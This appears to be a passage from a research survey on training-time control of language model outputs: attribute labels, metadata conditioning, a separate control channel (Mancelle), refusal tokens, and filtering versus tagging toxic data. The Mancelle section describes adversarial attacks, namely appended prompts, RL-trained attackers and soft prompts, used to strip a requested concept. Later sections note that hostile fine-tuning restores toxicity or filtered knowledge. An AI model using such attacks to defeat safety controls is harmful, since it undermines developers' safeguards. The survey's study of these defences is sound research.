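Real attributes are also correlated, which makes some combinations even rarer. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 sentences labelled as insults, 1,900 of which are also labelled toxic. The other 100 are "insulting but not toxic", and many of these are probably cases where one of the scorers made a mistake. A user who asks for that combination gets text that resembles those mistakes. The simplest remedy is to merge attributes that nearly always occur together. Otherwise, the developer can leave out some labels at random during training, so the model learns to respond to each label without the others. Even then,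 a request for text without insults will make the output less toxic, because such text is less toxic.

### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, conditioned a chat model on seven attributes at once. They worked at NVIDIA and added the labels late, at the stage where a pretrained model learns to answer users. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They took 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset with crowdsourced ratings of each reply. They kept seven of its 13 attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9.
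2. They trained a language model, the *attribute predictor*, to read a prompt and a reply and write out the seven ratings.
3. The predictor labelled the Open Assistant replies again, along with 348,600 conversations from a dataset that had no such ratings.
4. They trained a second model to write each reply given the prompt and the predicted ratings.
5. This model wrote new replies with quality set to 9. The predictor rated them, and the model trained on them with the ratings they had actually received.

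Seven ten-point scales allow ten million combinations, so fewer than 400,000 conversations can cover only a small part of them. Two parts of the procedure help with correlated attributes, though neither supplies examples of unusual combinations. The predictor generates each rating based on the earlier ones, which should keep the ratings consistent. In step 5, Dong and colleagues requested only combinations that occurred in the training data.

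Dong and colleagues added the components one at a time and had GPT-4 grade the replies to 80 questions. Without attribute labels, the model reached 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score. Using the human ratings as labels raised this to 96.2%, and extra training on the 3,400 best replies raised it to 98.1%. Replacing the human ratings with the predictor's raised it again to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think the predictor evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators, which is plausible. But 80 questions is a small test, and GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long replies, as this model's were. The result doesn't show that the predictor rated toxicity or humour better than people did.

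The toxicity setting had a modest effect. On 100 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, the average Perspective score was 0.063 with toxicity set to 0, and rose to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 at settings of 3, 6 and 9. Even the highest setting produced mostly mild text. The humour setting affected more than tone. When asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, the model replied that it didn't know any.

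Such weak effects probably arise because SteerLM's training doesn't explicitly enforce the requested values, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024). The paper's revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several replies from the trained model and uses the ratings to calculate how likely each reply should be given the requested values. Further training then moves the model towards those probabilities.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a worse problem with its own version of SteerLM, in which the model moved far from its starting point and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from the original in both labelling and training, so the result is weak evidence against the original.

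Combining rating schemes can also require rescaling. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a predictor trained on two datasets to give nine ratings. Its developers first had to convert the Open Assistant ratings to the other dataset's scale of 0 to 4.

### Web addresses, topics and quality scores

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took up CTRL's idea of using web addresses as labels in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the last 10%. They trained the model to predict only the document's text, because training it to predict the domain as well slightly hurt results.

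The main aim of adding web addresses to the training documents was faster learning. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, with addresses on the documents until a final stage of plain text, averaged 56.7 on ten tasks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The final stage was essential, because when every document carried an address throughout training, accuracy on a set of hard science questions without an address fell from 42.7 to 28.8.

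The addresses also gave some control. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6 when it began with 4chan's. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com worked too, presumably because the model had learned something from the words used in real ones. The average Detoxify score of otherwise unprompted text fell severalfold when Wikipedia's address came first. This doesn't show that the address controls toxicity separately from subject and style, since the model may have been writing encyclopedia articles.

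Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with labels from learned scorers. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and left the label empty for a random 10% of the text. Only the full web address sped up learning, and only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the average score was 46.9 with the web address and 46.7 with ordinary training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation based on artificial languages. A model trained with labels learns less well to infer the type of text from the text itself, so it does worse on short prompts and catches up on longer ones.

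In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried finer labels and placed them either before or after the text. The table gives average scores on nine tasks, with five worked examples per question:

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3 | 46.8 |
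| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five fixed tokens, the same for every text | 47.1 | Not tested |

So quality scores and topics failed earlier at least partly because the labels were coarse. Training with the fine quality score before the text matched ordinary training with 40% fewer tokens, but this saving corresponds to a gain of only 0.6 points. In the last row, five tokens that carry no information about the text gave most of the same gain, so the labels' content may explain only part of it.

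The benefits of individual labels did not add up when the labels were combined. With both an address and a fine quality score, the model learned faster at first but ended level with ordinary training. In the earlier study, a model trained with an address and a coarse quality score scored 46.1, lower than one trained without labels. These results give developers who want many attributes for control little reason to expect faster learning as well. Even the speed-up from addresses alone isn't fully settled, since Fan and colleagues failed to reproduce MeCo's gain on their own data and tests.

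The label has to come before the text if users are to control what the model generates. A label after the text trains the model to classify that text, which can help it learn but doesn't let users request particular attributes.

Different labels were best for control and for speed. With guidance at a strength of 1.5, the coarse topic and format labels raised GPT-4o's rating of health texts from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10, and of history texts from 5.4 to 7.2. An ordinary model given the same words and guidance reached only 7.7 and 6.0. For history texts with the label "Quality Score: 5", however, the ordinary model did better than the one trained on quality scores (7.0 against 6.5). The ratings covered coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, so they measure control only indirectly. Strong guidance could also lead the model to write false statements. With a fashion-blog label and a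 strength of 4, it wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

### Labels from inside another model

Topics, ratings and addresses all require someone to decide in advance what to label. Castillo and colleagues instead take their labels from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme or style, though nobody specified them beforehand. They trained two models this way, together called Mancelle, with 3 billion and 400 million parameters.

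They used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and prepared the labels for the larger Mancelle as follows:

1. They split 54 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately. For each feature, they recorded its strongest response anywhere in the segment. More than 1,000 features were active in an average segment.
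2. They dropped features that were active in fewer than 0.001% or more than half of the segments. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then judged from descriptions and examples whether each feature was consistent and meaningful. This left 16,261.
3. They grouped features with similar descriptions, first merging near-synonyms and then related themes. This gave 1,714 groups, of which more than 400 were still active in an average segment, most of them very general.
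4. They selected the groups that best covered the corpus with at most about 100 active per segment. The final vocabulary has 844 units, which cover 7,208 of the original features.

The generator receives only some of this information. For each segment, the software picks a random number of active units, usually a dozen or so and never more than 48, starting with those that respond most strongly for their kind. It also picks some inactive units to indicate what the segment does not contain. The possible combinations far outnumber the segments in any corpus, so the method depends on the generator learning what each unit contributes and combining units in new ways.

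### A control channel that the text cannot change

With control tokens, the label and the text share one input, so a prompt can counteract the label. Castillo and colleagues explain why in terms of an ordinary model's prediction. If f is the kind of text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, then

p(next token | text so far) = Σ over f of p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

The last term is the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing. The prompt's writer can change that estimate, sometimes with just a few sentences in the style of Reddit. If the model receives f directly, this term drops out of the formula.

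Mancelle receives f through a separate *encoder*, a network that reads only the units. The *decoder*, which writes the text, can look up the encoder's output at every token but sends nothing back to the encoder. A hostile prompt can therefore still influence the text, but it can't change the control signal.

The model might learn to ignore the encoder if the earlier text revealed what came next. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues cut the training documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to continuations from other documents. At these joins, the model can detect the change of subject only from the units. The inactive units at a join include those that the original continuation would have activated most strongly relative to the new one.

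A second objective lets the model run without a user's request. While it reads one segment, it also learns to predict which units will be active in the next:

total loss = loss on the next token + 0.1 × loss on the next segment's units

During generation, these predictions become the control signal for the next segment. To steer the output, the software mixes them with the units that represent the request. It can find those units by comparing texts that show a concept with texts that don't, or a small trained network can derive them from a one-sentence description. This reduces the problem of pre-committing, because a user can request a concept that has no unit of its own, as long as some mixture of the 844 units expresses it.

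### How well Mancelle follows requests

Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models on conversations, about 30% of which had replies steered in random directions. They then tested 100 concepts. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency.

The closest comparison was with Pythia-2.8B-SFT, an open model of similar size fine-tuned on the same conversations without the steered ones. Mancelle followed requests more strongly than Pythia did when Pythia was controlled by a written instruction, by separate fine-tuning for each concept, or by either of two methods that alter internal activity. One of those two methods came close, but only when its text quality had collapsed. However, Pythia followed requests more strongly than Mancelle once it had also trained on the steered conversations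 with the concept written in the prompt. So ordinary fine-tuning can produce strong control, at least when nobody is trying to undo it.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much more capable model, followed written instructions about as strongly as Mancelle followed its units and wrote better replies. Mancelle was trained on less than 5% as many tokens as Qwen.

Its advantage was clearest under attack. The attacker appended text to each user instruction to remove the requested concept while keeping the reply readable. In one attack, a language model proposed and improved these additions. In another, an attacker model was trained with reinforcement learning to write them. A third attack used *soft prompts* instead of words. These are numerical inputs optimised with full access to the model.

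| Model and method of control | Concept score kept after proposed additions | Concepts broken by the trained attacker | Concept score kept after soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, trained to follow written requests | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, trained on written lists of units | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

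Qwen with a written instruction kept only 26% of its concept score after the proposed additions. The comparison favours a separate channel by design, because the attacker could write in the channel that carried Qwen's instruction but not in the one that carried Mancelle's units. The setup is still realistic, since a company can keep its control signal away from users. Attacks that alter the model's internal activity weakened Mancelle about as much as they weakened the other methods. Castillo and colleagues say an attacker might also manipulate the units the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to its internals.

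Pythia and Qwen differ from Mancelle in many ways, so the 400-million-parameter experiment is a better test of the training method. Its control model was a decoder-only model with 399 million parameters, compared with Mancelle's 412 million, and was trained on the same data. After the attacks through the input, Mancelle's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, and the control's best was 0.83. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the labels. Separating them would require a third model that sees the same units as ordinary control tokens throughout pretraining.

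The larger Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, below Pythia-2.8B-SFT (38.6%) and Qwen (57.0%). Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to training Mancelle for nearly ten passes over the same corpus. They reused the corpus because labelling takes a lot of compute. It took 5–10% of the compute budget for this small corpus, and they estimate it would take about half as much compute as pretraining if every token were new.

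### Are machine-found features valid labels?

A unit can be useful for training even if its description is wrong. The generator is trained on text and the units that accompany it, without the descriptions, so it can learn from any unit that carries information about the segment. The description matters when somebody uses it to make a request or to find out what the model is learning to control.

The direct evidence on the features' quality is thin. Castillo and colleagues inspected 150 features themselves and agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna's verdict on about 80%. As with rare toxicity, a judge could score nearly as high by always giving the more common verdict. If people would reject three quarters of the features, as the filtering did, a judge that rejected every one would agree with them 75% of the time. The check also assessed whether a feature is consistent and meaningful in general, so it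 doesn't give a unit's recall or false positive rate on actual segments.

False positives could be common, because a unit counts as active if any of its features responds at all to any token. Suppose each feature responds wrongly to one token in 1,000, independently. A unit with five features, the median number, would then be wrongly active in 47% of 128-token segments (1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰). The software prioritizes the strongest responses, which should remove most of these errors from the active units it gives the model. The inactive units are probably more reliable, since a unit counts as inactive only if none of its features responds anywhere in the segment.

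The descriptions are weaker. Many of the original ones were empty or wrong, so Castillo and colleagues generated new ones from examples. Even then, choosing units by how well their descriptions matched a request gave a signal almost unrelated to the one calculated from example texts. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The trained network raised this to 0.41 on new concepts, which is still far from a match.

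The steering results give some indirect support. The judge looked for the concept in the reply and did not use the autoencoder, so Mancelle couldn't score well just by reproducing the features' quirks. This shows that mixtures of units carry usable meaning, but not that any single unit matches its description. A developer who wants to rely on one unit, for example to keep insults out, should check it by hand like any other scorer, including on harmless text in different dialects.

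### Adding tokens to a finished model

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids pretraining. It keeps an existing chat model unchanged and learns a few new input vectors, which serve as control tokens, for each category of request the model should refuse. Its categories were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which a service might want to block for children but allow for adults. The tokens for the active categories go before the user's message. With five tokens per category, Llama-3.1-8B needs only about 20,500 trained parameters for each, and a developer can add a category later without changing the model or the existing tokens.

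Tokens trained separately may interfere with one another, so Peng and colleagues also train them together. Five categories give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations with at least one active. They group the combinations by *order*, the number of active categories, and give each order the same total number of examples, divided equally among its combinations. If the five single categories use 100 examples each, the ten pairs also get 500 in total, or 50 each. This limits the total number of examples, but each combination gets fewer as categories are added. With ten categories, the 252 combinations of five would share 1,000 examples, or about four each.

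The model learns to give a standard refusal to requests in an active category. For harmless requests, training penalises any difference between its predictions with the tokens and without them. With one category active, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the requests it should have refused and 4.3% of those it should have answered. With four active, it refused 100% and 1.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly as many correct refusals, but the model also refused 6–7% of the requests it should have answered. With a written instruction, the model correctly refused only 76.7% of requests with one category active and 44.5% with four. The test requests were generated the same way as the training requests, so real users' messages would probably be harder.

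These tokens control whether the model answers, which is easier than controlling how it writes. They also enter through the same input as the user's message, so they aren't protected by separation as Mancelle's signal was. But they need only a few hundred examples per category, so they are a sensible first attempt when a developer finds after training that an attribute is missing. If the unchanged model can't recognise the attribute, a few learned vectors are unlikely to be enough, and the developer will have to label text and train the model itself.

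## Tagging unwanted text or removing it

After scoring a corpus, a developer can tag the flagged text with a control token or delete it. Tagging lets the model learn from all of the text, including passages the scorer flagged by mistake. However, the model can then write insults for anyone who supplies that token or finds a prompt with the same effect. Deleting the flagged text weakens that ability but also removes the facts, vocabulary and dialects it contains.

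Tagging unwanted text should in theory give much the same result as removing it, since a perfect model with document labels would write the same text either way. The difference in practice depends a good deal on how strict the filter is and what the unwanted text contains.

### Further training on clean or toxic pages

Besides their toxicity token, Gehman and colleagues tested a simpler use of the scores. They trained GPT-2 for three more passes on the least toxic 2% of OWTC documents. For comparison, they trained another copy on the most toxic 2%. The table gives the toxicity probabilities, with *Plug and Play Language Models* in the last row:

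| | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Trained further on the least toxic 2% | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Trained further on the most toxic 2% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| *Plug and Play* (10 continuations per prompt) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

If all continuations are equally likely to be toxic, the clean documents cut the toxicity rate per continuation from 2.6% to 1.0% on non-toxic prompts and from 8.1% to 3.5% on toxic ones. Both are reductions of about 60%, compared with 11 to 13% for the token.

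Perplexity on ordinary web text was nearly the same for the model trained on clean text (18.6) and the one trained on toxic text (18.5). So we can't tell from perplexity whether a model writes a toxic text in 9% of unprompted batches or in 93%.

For the last row, Gehman and colleagues ran *Plug and Play* on a larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters instead of 124 million, and drew each token from the ten most likely ones. The size probably made little difference, because the two sizes of plain GPT-2 had the same toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts (0.47 in that comparison). The smaller number of samples matters more, so it is unclear whether *Plug and Play* was better than training on clean documents.

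GPT-2 had already learned from toxic pages, so none of this is filtering in the strict sense. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some of those pages, or that toxic examples are harder to unlearn than others. Filtering before training starts should avoid that problem.

### Filtering and three other objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared control tokens with four other uses of the same scores, applying all of them from the start of training. In the formulas below, s is the score of a segment, t is a threshold, and training maximises the sum of each formula over the corpus.

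**Filtering** drops any document whose average segment score is too high:

log p(document) if the average of s is below t, and 0 otherwise

The model makes extra passes over the remaining documents until it has processed the same 3.32 billion tokens as the others.

**Unlikelihood training** adds a penalty for each token in a badly scored segment:

Σ over good segments of log p(segment) + α × Σ over tokens in bad segments of log(1 − p(token))

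If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 10% in a bad sentence, the word's term in the objective is −0.11. At 90% the term is −2.3, so the objective penalizes unwanted words most when the model gives them a high probability.

**Reward-weighted regression** keeps all the text but gives worse segments less weight:

Σ over segments of log p(segment) × exp(−s/β)

**Advantage-weighted regression** replaces −s with e − s, where e is the score that the model expects at that point in the text:

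Σ over tokens of log p(token) × exp((e − s)/β)

A segment that is cleaner than expected therefore counts for more. A second term trains the model to predict e.

Filtering reduced unwanted output more than any objective except control tokens on toxicity and personal data, and more than any other objective on Python style. Filtering's scores were still improving when training ended. The two weighted objectives achieved little, and one likely reason is the choice of β. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in reward-weighted regression, so a sentence that is certainly toxic (s = 1) still has a weight of 0.37. For personal data they set β to 10, so a 20-character segment containing an email address, which scores 0.05, has a weight of 0.995 and is treated almost as it would be in ordinary training.

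Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially and resisted hostile prompts better than any other method. The worst prompt listed against it led to an average toxicity score of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for control tokens. But the same model became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. In an insulting sentence, the objective penalises harmless words such as "would" and "there" as well as "idiot", and the threshold was almost as strict as the one for control tokens, so training probably made a good deal of harmless language less likely. On personal data, unlikelihood training helped only slightly and was the least robust method.

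After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the models averaged as follows:

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Control tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the model learned very little from reward-weighted regression on toxicity. The weights may not be the only cause, because Korbak and colleagues used batches 16 times as large for both weighted objectives on toxicity as for the other objectives, which left about 3,100 updates instead of 50,000.

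Filtering and tagging have nearly the same averages. For toxicity, the gap is 0.4 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Korbak and colleagues found a larger gap on another measure, the distance between a model's predictions and GPT-3's, where filtering did worst on personal data and code style. They note that this measure favours models trained like GPT-3, on unfiltered text. When models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, filtering was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary training.

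The tokens and the filter also differed in granularity. The tokens labelled sentences or lines, while the filter kept or dropped whole documents, and no model was trained on documents with only the flagged sentences removed. The tokens' advantage on toxicity could therefore come partly from finer labels.

### What a stricter filter costs

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, give a clearer picture of the price. At DeepMind, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, after deleting all documents above a given Perspective score. They then measured each model's *loss*, the average of −log p per token, on held-out C4 pages. In the table, clean pages score below 0.1 and toxic pages 0.5 or more:

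| Deleted if the score exceeds | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Loss on clean pages | Loss on toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing deleted) | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter roughly halves the rate of toxic continuations, by the same conversion as before, and barely affects loss on clean pages. The strictest filter raises perplexity by 19% on clean pages and to about two and a half times its unfiltered level on toxic pages. It also lowers accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 50.1% to 34.9%. Overall, the resulting model predicts C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

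Most of the deleted text was harmless by Perspective's standard. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. For each of these, the filter at 0.2 deleted about 25 documents and the filter at 0.05 deleted about 130. Even so, annotators rated the filtered models' continuations about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent as the unfiltered model's, with ratings within 1 to 4%.

Welbl and colleagues also had people judge toxicity, which matters because Perspective had both filtered the corpus and scored the output. They chose 300 continuations per model, oversampling high-scoring ones, had at least three annotators rate each, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. The human ratings confirmed that the methods work, and average toxicity as rated by people fell roughly in line with Perspective's scores.

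After strong detoxification, the annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. False positives make up a larger share of the flags as toxic text becomes rarer, whether in a model's output or in a corpus. A developer who keeps tightening the filter to remove the last flags therefore mostly removes harmless text.

Some of those false alarms involve text about particular groups of people. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

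### Whose text disappears

Filtering increased the loss on every kind of text that Welbl and colleagues tested, but by different amounts. For Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering increased the loss more for women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. A filter can therefore introduce a bias that the original model didn't have.

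Performance also fell more on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned ones, as Xu and colleagues found for other detoxification methods. The dialect made up only about 0.07% of C4 documents to begin with.

Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in African American English and White-aligned English as prompts. With the strictest filter, Perspective gave toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14, respectively. Human ratings of 100 continuations per group showed no such gap (0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04). The sample is small, but the gap in Perspective's scores may come from the scorer rather than the model.

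A filter can also make text much less likely while barely raising its loss. If a passage of 100 tokens becomes 100 times less likely, its loss per token rises by only ln(100)/100, or 0.046. A loss increase that looks negligible may therefore mean the model has almost stopped writing about a subject. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

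Tagging keeps mislabelled dialect text in the training data, although such text becomes rarer after the good token, whereas filtering removes it entirely. Hartmann and colleagues point out that circular evaluation can't reveal this loss. A sensible check is to measure, before training, what share of each dialect and topic the filter would delete.

### Recognising toxicity

A model trained on few insults may be worse at detecting them, which matters to a company that wants to use it for moderation. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4. The researchers filtered the corpus at five Perspective thresholds, then trained each model further on labelled collections of offensive and hateful text. Stricter filtering reduced the amount of toxic text the models generated but also made them worse at recognising it.

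The filters also hurt question answering on subjects unrelated to toxicity:

| Deleted if the score exceeds | Data kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The researchers say this may just be the effect of having less data, but another of their experiments makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. When they filtered C4 for quality, a model trained on only 46% of the corpus still answered questions 0.7% better than one trained on all of it. The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount.

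Toxic pages are often well written. In the Pile, the other corpus in the study, highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than less toxic ones, and books were both the most toxic source and among the best written. Filtering for quality therefore made models generate more toxic text. A developer who filters for both quality and toxicity can expect the two filters to partly counteract each other.

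The most surprising result came from an *inverse* filter, which removed the least toxic pages (those scoring below 0.06), or 8% of the data. The model trained on the remaining pages was the best at recognising toxicity on every test set and improved by 1.7% at question answering. Pages with extremely low scores may be mostly text that teaches a model little, such as lists and standard notices, though the study doesn't establish this.

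Removing whole sources instead of scored pages involves a similar trade-off. Removing books, about 7% of the text, from the Pile made a model trained on the rest 6.2% better on the toxic-output tests, but 1.3% worse at recognition and 2.7% worse at question answering. Removing Wikipedia instead made the model 4.2% worse on toxic output, presumably because less of the remaining text was neutral in tone.

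Filtering out toxic text appears to only modestly reduce a model's ability to recognise toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations, and its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter. Further training on labelled examples evidently makes up for much of what a model missed. A tagged model should lose even less, since it has read the toxic text and learned to predict its label, but Korbak and colleagues did not test this.

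Thresholds don't carry over between these studies, so the share of text deleted is a safer guide to how strict a filter is. A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, but only 0.6% of the C4 documents in the DeepMind study scored that high. The first study used a version of C4 that kept pages containing blocklisted words, which are usually deleted. That can hardly explain a fortyfold difference, so the two teams probably also scored long pages differently.

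### Replacing the unwanted part

Tan and colleagues object to plain removal for another reason. A model trained only on safe text gets no examples of unsafe openings followed by safe continuations, yet users will give it unsafe openings. Control tokens for whole sentences have much the same problem.

*Self-improving pretraining* keeps the opening of a text and changes what follows. It works through each document in chunks of 128 tokens, giving a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters the earlier text and the next chunk. The model should copy the chunk exactly if it is safe and write a safe version if it is not. In training, the reward for a safe chunk was 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. For an unsafe chunk, the reward was the average of a quality rating and a safety rating. The trained model preserved about 98% of the tokens in safe chunks and 63% in unsafe ones.

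Tan and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on web text and on the rewritten chunks. They also tried letting a judge choose between the rewrite and the model's own attempt, with the better of the two as the training target. The quality column gives the share of comparisons that each model won against an existing Llama model of the same size:

| Training text | Safety score | Quality, ordinary openings |
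|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten chunks | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Rewrite or own attempt, chosen by a judge | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the safety gain, while the judge mainly improves the writing. The absolute safety scores need some caution, because a judge finds less to call unsafe in text that makes little sense. The model trained on original chunks scored 85.2, well above the 76.9 of the Llama model that nearly always beat it on quality.

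Tan and colleagues also tested something close to late filtering by training the existing Llama model further on SlimPajama, a version of the RedPajama web corpus filtered more strictly for safety and quality. The model's safety score hardly changed, rising from 76.9 to 77.0. Further training on RedPajama text selected to be particularly unsafe lowered the score to 75.5. Gehman and colleagues got a much larger effect from further training, but they used the cleanest 2% of their corpus. Ordinary clean text seems to change a pretrained model little because it is too similar to what the model already writes, which would also explain why a loosely defined good token has little effect.

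The full method needs far more computation than labelling. Tan and colleagues reached the 91.1 safety score with the existing model when the judge chose among 16 attempts and the original chunk. Comparing all 17 in pairs takes 136 comparisons for every 128 tokens of text, or 680 if the judge repeats each one five times. A toxicity classifier would score the same passage once, or a few times if it scores each sentence separately.

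Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined tagging and removal in *Safety Pretraining*. They used a classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text, rewrote unsafe material in a safer context, and added text that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and explains why. They also marked harmful passages with a special token, which they used during generation to steer the model away from such text. Together, these steps reduced the success rate of attacks on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. This is good evidence that tagging and removal can work together, but not that the tags caused most of the reduction.

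### Manners and knowledge

The best argument for removing text applies to dangerous information. Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and that training can easily restore toxicity. Three passes over about 150,000 toxic documents made GPT-2 far more toxic. GPT-2 had already been trained on many insults, so this doesn't test a filtered model, but a filtered model could probably learn rudeness too, since it takes little specialised knowledge.

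Technical knowledge is harder to restore after filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times the resistance provided by existing safeguards added after pretraining, and unrelated abilities did not suffer. However, a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if somebody puts it in the prompt or a search tool finds it.

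Tagging dangerous facts with a control token would be a poor substitute for removing them, because the model would still learn them. Safety would then depend on nobody ever requesting them under the wrong label.

Keeping some toxic text in the training data, however, can make toxicity easier to remove later. Li and colleagues found that their models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts increased, but also represented toxicity more distinctly from other properties of text. When they adjusted the models' internal activity during generation, models trained on some toxic data balanced low toxicity and general ability better than the one trained only on clean text. This supports keeping toxic text only if the developer will apply such a correction.

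### Using the labels when the model writes

A developer can also delete flagged text from the main corpus and still make use of it. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained two helper models, an expert on wanted text and an anti-expert on unwanted text. During generation, software combines their predictions with the main model's:

p(word) ∝ p(main) × ( p(expert) / p(anti-expert) )^α

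This works like guidance, except that the predictions being compared come from the two helper models. The main model needs no retraining and the helper models can be much smaller, but all three have to run for every word. As with guidance, raising the strength also amplifies the scorer's mistakes.

In a simpler approach, Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the lowest-scoring one. This gave a toxicity probability of 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.17 for the strictest training filter. Combining the two methods lowered these to 0.08 and 0.01. The classifier was trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also used, so it isn't fully independent of Perspective. Still, checking the output can achieve much of what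 developers often expect from a training filter, though it can require up to four times as much generation.

### When to tag and when to remove

Light filtering is usually worthwhile. Deleting the 2% of C4 with the highest scores did not harm question answering, and deleting 15% barely affected how well a model predicted clean pages. The harm grows once the filter removes text that seems only slightly problematic.

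For toxicity and similar properties of style, the rest is better tagged than deleted, especially if the model will be used for content moderation, if the scorer makes many mistakes about a dialect or topic, or if the corpus is barely large enough for the planned training. Tagging depends on the developer controlling the software that supplies the good token, which a company can't rely on if it publishes the weights.

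A developer could combine deletion and tagging on the hand-checked corpus from the earlier example. Deleting only segments that score 0.8 or more would remove a quarter of the toxic text, along with harmless segments making up 0.13% of the corpus. The developer could then put the bad token on segments between 0.3 and 0.8, which contain another two thirds of the toxic text. The remaining text, labelled good, would be about 0.13% toxic. Deleting everything above 0.3 would leave equally clean text but would also remove harmless segments making up 6.6% of the corpus.

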